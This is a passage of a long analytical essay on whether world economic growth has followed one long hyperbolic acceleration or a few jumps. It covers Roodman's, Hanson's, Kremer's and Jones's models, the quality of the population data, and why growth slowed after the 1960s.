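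Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. This close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the simulated histories spread out widely and Roodman had fitted the model to the same data.

He therefore ran a harder test. To judge the figure for 1820, for example, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and found the real figure's percentile among them. He did this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no runs of high or low values.

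Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the model included the faster growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, the chance of any three given dates all being that high would be one in a thousand. All four figures since 1990, however, were lower than the model predicted. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest. Growth that was first too fast for the curve and later too slow fits better with separate bursts, such as the growth modes proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, than with one smooth acceleration.

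With a b of 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the formula for years left predicts growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and about 8.6% in 2026. Output at PPP grew by 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by about 3% a year since 2018. Growth was therefore a little over half the predicted rate in 2019 and is now little more than a third of it.

Output has only recently begun to fall noticeably below the curve. Roodman also drew a straight line through the data, without randomness, on a graph whose scales turn a hyperbola into a straight line. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Extended back from those two values, it gives about $79 trillion for 2019, only 8% above the actual $73.6 trillion. But output on the line rises by nearly two-thirds between 2018 and 2025, while in the World Bank's PPP figures it rose by about 23%.

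This resembles what happened to the population forecast. In 2000, von Foerster's curve was 27 years from reaching infinity, its total was about 14% too high, and its growth rate was more than double the real one. By 2020 it was wrong by a factor of nearly four. In 2019, Roodman's curve was 28 years from reaching infinity, and its errors were similar but somewhat smaller. Output need not diverge from its curve as population did, since its growth has fallen less than population growth and has held roughly level since 2000. But the close match between curve and output in 2019 is poor evidence that the curve still described how output was growing.

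A forecaster could also keep Roodman's b but start from the world's current growth rate. At 3% a year and a b of 0.55, about 60 years remain, which moves the singularity from 2047 to around 2086. Growth would pass 30% a year about six years before that. This is still within Christiano's range of 20 to 80 years, but it assumes that growth starts accelerating again immediately. Each further decade of steady 3% growth would push the date back ten years.

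Roodman's test shows that the slow growth of the last few decades is hard to dismiss as ordinary random variation around an unchanged trend. The test cannot distinguish a permanent slowdown from "merely a century-scale pause," and Roodman doesn't claim to know which this is. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

### What infinity stands for

Johansen and Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, regard singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime." Some factor that was too small to matter earlier becomes important as the date of the singularity approaches. Whether the forecast of very fast growth holds depends on what that factor is and how early it takes effect.

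One candidate is delay. The equation treats growth as continuous, with each gain feeding into the next at once, but inventions take time to develop and spread. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of the last generation's output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. Each input therefore grows from 1 to 2 and then 6, while output grows from 1 to 4 and then 36. Output reaches 1,764 in the next generation and over three million in the one after that.

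With this delay, output stays finite however long the process runs, but growth is still explosive. If a generation lasts 25 years, growth averages 5.7% a year in the first generation, 9% in the second, 17% in the third and 35% in the fourth.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) derives a general rule for feedback loops in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems. A loop can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Each round must therefore be shorter than the last, and the lengths must shrink towards zero quickly enough for all the rounds to fit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, whether a second or a decade, the loop cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round adds, though growth can still be faster than any exponential. In one of Ord's examples, a quantity increases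 by its own square in each round, as the inputs do in Roodman's illustration.

Ord also describes a less dramatic course, in which the acceleration is temporary. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth speeds up only while the rounds are getting shorter. Once they reach their minimum length, growth settles at a constant rate. That rate could be anything from slightly above today's to hundreds of per cent, depending on the minimum length and how much each round adds. Growth later slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling.

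The singularity also depends on the form of the equation. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of output instead of a power of it, output still grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Roodman notes that an earlier model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee has this property. Growth could therefore have accelerated in the past even if the predicted date of the singularity is an artefact of the formula.

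Natural resources could have a harsher effect. In another simulation, Roodman adds a stock of resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. At first the extra resources bring the take-off forward by a thousand years. Then the growing economy drains them faster than they recover, and output collapses. Roodman takes this as a sign that such systems are unstable, not as a forecast, because the people in the simulation never respond to scarcity by changing technology or behaviour. But it shows that limited resources can prevent lasting explosive growth as well as infinite output.

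With a b of 0.55, the curve predicts that growth rises tenfold, from 3% to 30% a year, only after output has become about 65 times larger. A limit far beyond that point would rule out infinite output but little else that the curve predicts. A limit at ten times today's output would keep growth from rising above about 11% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown but well short of explosive.

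Population growth began to slow much earlier than von Foerster's formula implied. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year, almost sixty years before the formula's doomsday, and then fell because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space.

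## Was past growth one long acceleration or a few jumps?

If growth had been speeding up for a long time before the 1970s, the slowdown since then looks like a pause. If growth had jumped only once, there would be no trend to resume. If it had jumped several times, another jump could follow, but the decades since the last one would tell us little about when.

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the main critique of the idea of one long acceleration. Garfinkel is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend.

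### Population figures before 1500

Early output figures are based on population estimates, so the case for a long acceleration depends on those estimates. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

For later centuries, most researchers depend on McEvedy and Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry compared six datasets and found that few, if any, are independent. His preferred dataset, HYDE, is nearly identical to the atlas for years before the mid-twentieth century. Kremer and Maddison also drew on the atlas. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied heavily on work from the 1940s, and they based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.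 Copying explains much of the agreement DeLong noticed among population estimates.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane has since criticised the atlas more severely, calling its figures for most countries before 1500, and many of its later ones, little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from what they believed about its economy, so using their figures as evidence of economic growth is partly circular.

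HYDE's compilers put the margin of error at 25% for 1700, 50% for 850, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC, and they give a second set of margins twice as wide. Errors that large can change the result. The table below starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, ends with Kremer's 425 million in 1500, and varies only the population in the year 1.

| Population in the year 1 | Average doubling time before | Average doubling time from then to 1500 |
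|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2,070 years | 790 years |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 231 million | 1,710 years | 1,710 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

Kremer's estimate for the year 1 implies that population growth sped up afterwards. If the true population was 36% higher, growth didn't change, and if it was 50% higher, growth slowed down. Christiano accepted this in a reply to Garfinkel's post. He thought the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to invalidate any inference about acceleration between the start of farming and 1500.

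### What Garfinkel's tests found

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation from the previous section to the population figures. When he used only the figures up to 1700, his estimate of the exponent b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so he could not reject a constant growth rate. When he began with the figures from 10,000 BC and added later ones one at a time, b did not become clearly positive until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made b positive for most of the period, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

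He had good reason to stop before the Industrial Revolution. An imaginary history with no growth until 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards contains one jump and no long acceleration, yet fitting the equation to it gives a clearly positive b. So a good hyperbolic fit to the whole record can't show that growth was accelerating before 1700.

The range from −0.2 to 0.5 rules out the strict version of the hypothesis, in which b is 1, but it doesn't rule out a b of 0.3, which also leads to a singularity. Roodman made this objection in the comments, and Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero matters more than whether it equals 1. Garfinkel's test found no acceleration before 1700, but the data are so poor that it could easily have missed one.

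Archaeology gives a second line of evidence. Researchers radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other deposits, then use the number from each period as a rough index of a region's population, after correcting for the greater loss of older deposits. Most of these series contain a short, steep rise, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many, population then levels off or falls. Population growth in the millennia containing these rises is comparable to the standard estimates for the years 1 to 1500, so growth in the later period may not have been unusually fast.

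Christiano wasn't persuaded, because the steep rises come at different times in different regions and do not match any one technological or social change. He had also simulated continuous growth with random shocks, and found that two exponential curves joined together often fit a single run well, even though the simulation contained no jumps. People who settle down also leave different kinds of remains, which could distort the radiocarbon counts just when farming spreads. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are useless for this question. He gave up on genetic estimates after a commenter explained that the "effective population size" they measure can fall while the actual population rises.

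China has the best early population records, and they show surges followed by contractions. According to the atlas, its population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. It more than doubled again in the eighteenth century, and Christiano wondered whether China was about to industrialise as well. Garfinkel thinks it was not. Farmers were planting maize and potatoes from the Americas on land unsuited to rice or wheat, and he cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter. Population can therefore surge without technology advancing faster, which is a problem for any study that uses population growth to measure technological progress. Christiano expected a smooth acceleration with a reasonable amount of noise to fit the Chinese series too, but neither he nor Garfinkel tested this.

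### The case for a single transition

Because the data provide little evidence either way, Garfinkel also relies on what historians know about preindustrial economies. In his reading, most prominent economic historians think economies began to grow in a different way around the Industrial Revolution, because a barrier fell or a new feedback began. He leans towards this view.

One of his reasons is that the change was so local. Britain had a tiny share of the world's people but produced far more than its share of the important inventions. China was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, yet historians generally think its technology hardly progressed in the same period. Modern growth rates also vary for reasons that have little to do with size. For much of its history, South Korea grew roughly ten times as fast as North Korea. If bad institutions can hold back one country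 today, similar barriers may once have held back every country.

Energy was another constraint until fossil fuels removed it. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their power or send it elsewhere.

The timing is a problem for the energy explanation, because growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800, while coal mattered little to world growth until the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel acknowledges. He attributes the earlier rise mainly to wider trade and the new crops, and links the two periods through the historian Robert Allen's account. In that account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal together made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and invention then became self-sustaining. Christiano replied that if conditions before the tipping point had already produced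 a great acceleration, that acceleration was most of what he wanted to forecast.

He also objected to the number of causes. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, finance and organised research. Unless something made them all change together, their effects would arrive at different times and growth would rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody can fully explain why. That is a fair answer, but it means the list alone gives no reason to expect a sudden change.

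Christiano treats Britain's lead over China as chance. He roughly guesses that a forecaster using Roodman's model in the year 1000 could have been wrong about the date of industrialisation by 500 to 1,000 years. Because the model allows for that much randomness, China's stagnation does not count against it, and its consistency with an industrial revolution around 1800 is only weak evidence for it.

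### Which of Christiano's replies hold up?

His main reply is that if the data are bad, we should go back to what we believed before we saw them. If we discard the figures for the years 1 to 1500, we lose one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but gain none against it. This is logically right, but the first two rows of *Hyperbolic growth*, the doublings that took 1,000 and 600 years, come almost entirely from that period. Without them, the list begins around 1570 and covers only the centuries that Garfinkel agrees were exceptional.

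Christiano thinks that, before looking at the data, we should favor continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters. A smooth hyperbola takes three, whereas three separate exponentials take six, a size and a growth rate for each. Extra parameters make it easier to fit any data, so the more complicated model should be preferred only if it fits much better. He adds that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of a folk belief in two great revolutions, which is as much guesswork as the population figures that Garfinkel rejects.

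Garfinkel thinks growth in each era was more likely irregular, beneath a rough ceiling, so this argument against three tidy exponentials doesn't apply to his view. He would also be surprised if one equation with a few fixed parameters described ten thousand years of economic life. His view is hard to refute because it predicts so little. Roodman complained that most of this literature never specifies how far, and in what pattern, real output may stray from a proposed curve, so neither side can claim the better fit. Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and put significant weight on all of them being in the past.

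Christiano's case is stronger after 1500. Nobody disputes that growth accelerated between 1500 and the 1970s, and a jump from one constant rate to another would not have produced so many intermediate doubling times. He is therefore right that three constant rates fit these centuries badly.

But a single transition could also have looked gradual. If growth takes off in one country and then spreads unevenly over three centuries, world output will accelerate smoothly even if each country changes abruptly. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out in the same discussion that a breakthrough barely affects total output while its sector is small. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming.

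It isn't clear how many jumps the modern period contains. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a fixed amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On that description, industrialisation was three steps instead of one, and whether growth came in a few jumps or accelerated gradually depends partly on the time scale one uses.

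### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson tried to use the idea of separate eras to forecast growth. He used DeLong's preferred output series, with different population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. He assumed that a faster-growing way of life starts as a tiny part of the economy, keeps its own growth rate, and eventually dominates.

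He combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which lets some transitions be sudden and others slow. When a is 1, the formula adds the two modes. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever is bigger, and when a is close to zero, the transition takes a very long time. His preferred fit, from a revision in May 2000, has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world output attributed to it |
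|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The economy grew about 246 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and 144 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. If the next jump is similar in size to either of these, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson also counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years. Another jump the size of the one from that mode to hunting would bring the doubling time to 2.1 weeks.

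The date of the next growth mode is harder to estimate. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only how much each mode grew while it was dominant moves the date to 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with the brain era give 2072 or 2120. Hanson concluded from this that a new mode may well appear within a century. By December 2000 he was more cautious, and in the abstract of that version, Hanson (2000), he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

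Hanson's model is closer to a hyperbola than it seems. Growth became 144 times as fast after farming had multiplied output by about 2^7.6, or roughly 190. A hyperbola with a b of about 0.94 would produce the same average acceleration over the era, and the same calculation for hunting gives about 0.89. If the modes continued in this way, each would end far sooner than the one before, and the sequence would also reach a singularity, as Roodman has noted. The main difference is that in Hanson's model decades of steady growth are normal and the next acceleration is sudden, while on a hyperbola the growth rate should rise continually.

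### How much can two transitions support?

Hanson's forecast, including its precise doubling time of "two weeks", depends heavily on which formula he uses. He also fitted a sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-mode version, so the data hardly favour either. But in the four-term version the next doubling time ranges from about 18 days to 4 years, and the sample dates run from 1963 to 2162. His first announcement of the forecast, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a similarly wide range of one month to four years and put the change within about fifty years.

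Hanson also could not match the 58-year term to any recognisable way of life, and suspected that it was there only to make the rise of industry gradual enough. This supports Christiano's point about the centuries after 1500, since even the leading model of separate growth modes needs an extra term to fit those centuries.

The doubling time of the earliest mode, hunting, is especially uncertain. It rests mainly on genetic evidence that the population two million years ago was about ten thousand, and such evidence is a poor guide to how many people were alive. If the population was that size 200,000 years ago instead, the hunting economy doubled about every 22,000 years, and farming grew only about 24 times as fast. If the next mode outpaced industry by the same factor, output would double about every three months.

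Hanson tested his models by using data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. This is a respectable result, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models can project an existing growth mode, not that they can predict a new one.

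We can run a rough version of the harder test with his own numbers. A forecaster in the farming era would have had one earlier transition to go by. If he had assumed another 246-fold jump, he would have been right to expect an enormous change, but his predicted doubling time would have been 3.7 years. The shortest the world has achieved so far is about 13 to 15 years. If he had assumed that farming would last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, instead of the actual 7.6, he would have predicted the transition more than a thousand years too late.

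Growth since 2000 provides another test of the three-mode model. Hanson's formula sets the growth rate at the midpoint of a transition to the average of the old and new modes' rates, which implies about 5.7% a year in 2020. Actual growth at PPP averaged 3.5% from 2000 to 2019, or about 4.2% with the allowance for new goods in DeLong's preferred series. Like Roodman's curve, the three-mode model did not predict the slowdown. The four-term version, with its constant 15-year doubling time, comes closer, at 4.7%.

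In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson later predicted that growth had sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. As support, he cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but we would also expect them if growth had accelerated continuously. They also fit poorly with his earlier model, in which the change from hunting to farming was sharp.

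The estimated chance of another jump depends on whether it is calculated per doubling of output or per year. Hanson's three modes contain about 26 doublings and two jumps, or one jump for every thirteen doublings. If the chance is the same in each doubling, there is about a 28% chance of a jump within the next four doublings, the far end of Christiano's range. Calculated per year, two jumps in two million years make another in the next eighty years very unlikely. Doublings are the more sensible unit because a larger economy gets more done in a year, but this assumes something about what causes jumps, and two jumps are too few to test it.

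*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) derives another date from saving and investment instead of past eras. It estimates that people have been devoting a growing share of capital to producing more capital, and that this trend could bring very fast growth around 2150.

### What survives of the "smart money" claim

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, used Roodman's projection in a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He later examined how much his case for rapid change depends on this dispute. His best guess is that past data fit an accelerating pattern reasonably well but ambiguously. If better data ruled that pattern out, he would turn to Hanson's modes, which also imply a dramatic acceleration this century, though he sees no strong reason why modes should follow a regular pattern.

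He also distinguishes the forecast from two other uses of history. First, history supports economic models in which automation leads to explosive growth. Those models would stand without that support, but his overall case would be somewhat weaker. Second, history answers people who think that any break with steady growth needs extraordinary proof. Here he needs to show only that growth has changed greatly before, which is true on both readings. This second argument is sound, but his fallback to Hanson is shakier because it does not address the possibility that industrialisation was the last jump.

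Christiano has defended his original sentence in similar terms. He called renewed acceleration "something like the modal guess", meaning the most likely of several outcomes, and thought this was "equally true on the revolutions model". In the same exchange, he summed up his view of a take-off soon, based on historical extrapolation, as "maybe, maybe not", which is much weaker than "smart money" suggests. Garfinkel thinks that if history did consist of jumps, the odds of at least one more should be above 50%, so the two disagree less about whether growth will accelerate again than about how it accelerated in the past.

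| Reading of the past | Growth eventually accelerates | It happens within 20 to 80 years | Doubling times shrink step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long acceleration, now paused | Likely | Plausible, if the pause ends soon | Yes |
| A series of jumps | More likely than not | Possible, but the timing is close to unknown | No, the change would be abrupt |
| A single industrial transition | No support from the curve | No support from the curve | No |

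Only the possibility in the third row weakens Christiano's argument, and the population figures are too poor to rule it out. A forecast of faster growth within a few doublings therefore has to assume that the causes of the earlier acceleration are still at work, or that something new will replace them.

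## Why did growth accelerate, and why did it slow after the 1960s?

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people make more inventions, which raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models this loop and derives hyperbolic growth from three simple assumptions. An extended version of the model also gives a reason for the acceleration to end.

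### Kremer's model

The first assumption is about production. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds a little less than the one before:

Y = A × p^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Output per person, Y/p, is A / p^(1−α), so better technology raises it and a larger population lowers it.

Kremer next assumes, as DeLong did, that population growth depends on income as Malthus described. Income per person therefore always returns to the level at which population is constant, and technology determines the size of the population. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, and a doubling supports eight times as many.

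Finally, everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs no more to make if ten million people use it than if ten do, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive the average person is. Combining the three assumptions gives

population growth rate = technology growth rate / (1 − α) = g × p / (1 − α)

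The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbola with b = 1. Because income per person stays constant, output follows the same curve.

In Kremer's population figures, which are weak before 1500, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. He also considered a rival explanation, in which existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge and the number of people doesn't matter. This explanation fits the historical record only if technology grows about eight times as fast each time its level doubles. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that much.

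Kremer's model applies to a connected world rather than to single countries. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from all over the world. Kremer also lets inventiveness vary with income and institutions, so he can answer Garfinkel's point that populous China fell behind Britain. But these assumptions make the theory hard to test by comparing countries that trade and copy from each other, so he needed places that had no contact.

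### Regions cut off after the ice age

When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The people in these regions started with similar technology, and the larger regions had room for more people. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans re-established contact around 1500.

The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

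| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | none given |

If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in the same order by technology as by size would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. That is decent evidence from so few cases, though a large landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

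The numbers fit much less well than the ranking. When Kremer set the model's one free constant to match the Old World, the model predicted less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. He could raise that prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. A worse problem is that the constant implies the Old World's population was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would become infinite about 73 years later, whereas Kremer's own figures show world population growing by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. The test therefore supports a link between population and invention but provides little evidence of how strong it is.

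### Where the loop broke

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to better technology, but real populations take time to grow and can only grow so fast. As technological progress accelerates, population growth eventually can't keep up. With α at two-thirds, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep incomes from rising. World population growth never got much above 2% a year, so once technology was improving by more than about 0.7% a year, incomes had to rise.

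Higher incomes then led people to want fewer children, partly because, according to Kremer, parents' time becomes more valuable and children need more education. Population growth therefore rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones. This fall in birth rates as societies grow richer, called the demographic transition, meant that higher output no longer led to faster population growth. World population growth has declined since its peak in the 1960s and was below 1% a year by 2020, as Ortiz-Ospina reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026).

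The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. He argues that output had been heading for a singularity in the early twenty-first century, and left that path around 1960 because population did. Alexander wrote the essay after a conversation with Christiano and credited him with most of its good ideas. Christiano, who wrote that "the smart money is on acceleration," therefore also helped develop the standard explanation of why growth stopped accelerating.

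Christiano has an unusual view of the Industrial Revolution. After the Black Death, English incomes rose because fewer people shared the land, then fell again between about 1450 and 1550 as the population recovered. From around 1650, population and income rose together. Christiano argues that this happened because technology had started to improve faster than people could multiply. Total output stayed on its old curve, but more of the growth now went into higher incomes instead of more people.

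That change mattered later because only people did research. In a farming society, more output meant more food, more people and more inventors. An industrial society can use its extra output to build tractors, but tractors don't do research. It can also spend more on research, but researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's, so a country that spends a fixed share of its income on research will employ about the same number of researchers after its income per person doubles.

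This explains why growth would stop accelerating but not why it would fall. In Kremer's extended model, income per person grows faster after the demographic transition, at least for a while, because technology is still speeding up and fewer new people share the gains. But actual growth in world output per person dropped sharply in the 1970s.

### Ideas get harder to find

Most economists who work on this question think each new advance takes more effort than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured this by comparing how fast various technologies improved with how many researchers were working on them.

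Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued at a steady pace for decades, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that the average researcher contributed less to growth over time in crop yields, in treatments for cancer and heart disease, and in the US economy as a whole. A follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, extended the finding beyond the United States.

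Charles Jones, one of the paper's co-authors, has built a theory of growth around this pattern. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the growth rate of technology, in its simplest form, as

growth rate of A = R / A^β

R is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.2 for computer chips, 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and 3 for the US economy. When β is 3, the same number of researchers produces an eighth of the percentage growth after each doubling of technology. Keeping technology growing by 1% a year then requires 3% more researchers every year.

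Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth comes from research inside the economy, but the number of researchers cannot rise faster than the population forever, so in the long run growth depends on how fast the population grows. With a β of 3, output per person eventually grows a third as fast as population.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If productivity naturally rises by fixed amounts, as Philippon claims, a falling percentage doesn't mean that research has become harder. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", but the estimated β for the whole economy is well above 1, and when β is above 1, even a fixed amount of progress takes more researchers each time.

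The same measurement raises a difficulty for Kremer's account of the past. In his farming economy with α at two-thirds, doubling technology brings eight times as many people. If research also becomes eight times less productive, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant. Growth accelerates only if land's share of output was less than a third. Kremer thought a third was a generous estimate, and if the share was a tenth, growth rises with population to the power of 0.7 and still accelerates. Nobody knows whether a β measured in modern laboratories applies to ancient farmers. Kremer's own rough estimate was equivalent to a β of 0.6, but it assumed that 1% population growth could sustain the 2% annual productivity growth of modern times, which Jones now thinks is far too optimistic.

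### Why growth has lasted anyway

If output per person grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth, population growth of 1% a year should raise output per person by about 0.3% a year. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones divides the difference roughly as follows.

| Source of US growth per person since 1950 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
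| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

These are rough estimates, and the split between population and research share depends on an assumed value for how strongly research raises income. But none of the sources other than population can keep growing forever. Average schooling in the US rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and it can't rise indefinitely. The share of young Americans finishing college has been roughly flat since the 1990s. The "better use of talent" comes largely from lower barriers for women and Black Americans, and those gains will end once the barriers are gone.

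Growth in research employment also seems to be slowing. In the United States, research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from then to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth slowed from 4.1% to 2.8%. Most of the slowdown disappears when China and Russia are included, though it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years produced new advances and how much was catching up. If the other sources of growth run out, Jones expects growth per person to fall from 2% a year towards 0.3%, although he thinks this could take another fifty or a hundred years.

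None of this makes stagnation inevitable. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, stresses that growth need not slow as ideas get harder to find, so long as research effort rises fast enough. Research effort has risen that fast for most of the last century, but it is unclear where the additional researchers will come from.

### What if population shrinks?

The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that the peak comes this century, up from about 30% in the UN's estimates a decade earlier. Women in rich countries already averaged 1.7 children each in 2015–2020, fewer than the slightly more than two needed to keep a population constant.

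A constant population would still produce new ideas, so living standards would keep rising, though more and more slowly. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that if the population shrinks, living standards instead approach a ceiling, because a finite amount of future research produces a finite amount of progress. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, for example, all future research adds up to only a hundred years' worth at today's level.

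When population shrinks, the limit on income per person can be low. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when population starts shrinking by 1% a year. If ideas get harder to find at the measured rate, income per person levels off only 60 to 90% above its starting level, and technology takes roughly a century to get halfway to its limit. Even if ideas never got harder to find, income per person would level off at about 2.7 times its starting level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

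He does not claim that it will happen. Some groups still have large families. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If such groups continue to have large families, they will become a growing share of humanity. That could make population grow again, but it would not restore Kremer's loop, because families whose size depends on custom produce steady population growth rather than growth that speeds up whenever output does.

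### How much of the slowdown is demographic?

The table splits growth in world output at PPP into growth in population and growth in output per person. The population figures come from Kremer up to 1990 and from the United Nations after that, and the per-person column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
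| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 2018–2025 | about 3% | 0.9% | about 2% |

From the 1960s to 2018–2025, output growth fell by about 2.2 percentage points and population growth fell by about 1.1. By this accounting, slower population growth accounts for half the slowdown. The share is smaller when output is measured at market exchange rates, because output per person slowed more on that measure. It is a bit over a third if we compare 1960–1973 with 2000–2024.

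But the timing is wrong for demography to be the main cause of the break itself. Growth dropped suddenly in the 1970s, and population explains only about a tenth of the fall between the first two rows. A shortage of inventors can't explain the rest, because children who were never born when birth rates fell in the late 1960s would not have started work until around 1990. Since then, population growth has kept falling while growth in output per person has partly recovered, and the two changes have roughly offset each other.

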